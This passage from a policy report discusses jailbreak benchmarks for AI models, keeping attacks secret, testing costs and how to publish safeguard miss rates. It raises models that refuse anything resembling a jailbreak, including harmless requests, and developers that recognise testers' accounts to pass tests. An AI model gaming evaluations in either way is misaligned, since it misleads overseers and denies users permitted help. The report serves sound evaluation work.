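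The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which reached version 1.0 in October 2026, is an early model for the common private test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't tune their models to them, but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence. The benchmark covers only single messages, and many of its requests concern subjects other than weapons and hacking.

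Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests. The models may be robust, they may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. They may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Such a model would do well against familiar jailbreaks but could still fail against one that looked different. A tester could check for this by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks and counting how many the model refuses.

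The tests are also hard to keep secret with a hosted model, because every test prompt ends up in the developer's logs. This is another reason to replace some of the goals each quarter. It would also help to test from ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, as GAO's investigators did, because a developer that recognises a tester's account can apply stricter filters to it.

The crudest way for a developer to lower its miss rate is to block more. Larkfield's overall false-positive rate is 0.05%, but the rate could be much higher in some subjects. If 240,000 of the wrongly blocked exchanges were among only 4 million harmless questions about biology, the rate for those questions would be 6%, or about one in 17. The report should therefore show each subject's false-positive rate next to its miss rate, so that anyone can see whether a developer improved one at the expense of the other.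 GovAI also recommends trusted access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight to compensate for looser restrictions. The report would need to show figures for these accounts separately.

### Cost to smaller firms

Specialists' time would be a large expense. At an assumed $200 an hour, 300 hours of testing per subject costs $60,000 a round, or $480,000 a year for two subjects tested every quarter. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but could be a serious burden for a start-up.

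Automated testing is much cheaper. FAR.AI's average costs imply that it spent only about $3,700 testing 1,000 random combinations on Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those figures exclude the work of building the tools, but a public body could build them once for everyone. Small firms could then start with an automated test and hire specialists only if their model did badly or was unusually capable. Exempting small firms completely would be risky, because attackers care about what a model can do regardless of its developer's revenue.

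### Publishing figures without false precision

The regulator needs more detail than the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that describing biological safety tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three tiers of disclosure. FAR.AI publishes its results without operational details and offers the full version to governments, other developers and established researchers on request. Larkfield could likewise publish its table and give the regulator the test logs and a file on each jailbreak.

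Even with intervals, the public table would look more exact than it is, because the intervals cover only sampling error. The safeguards missed 6% of the planted requests, but if they missed half of the real harmful ones, Larkfield would have about 1,200 misses, nearly five times the top of the published interval. Larkfield should state beside the figure that the estimate depends on the planted requests, and round it to "probably tens to hundreds, and possibly more". It should also keep the exact counts on file, so that the regulator can recalculate the estimate if the planted requests turn out to have been too easy to catch.
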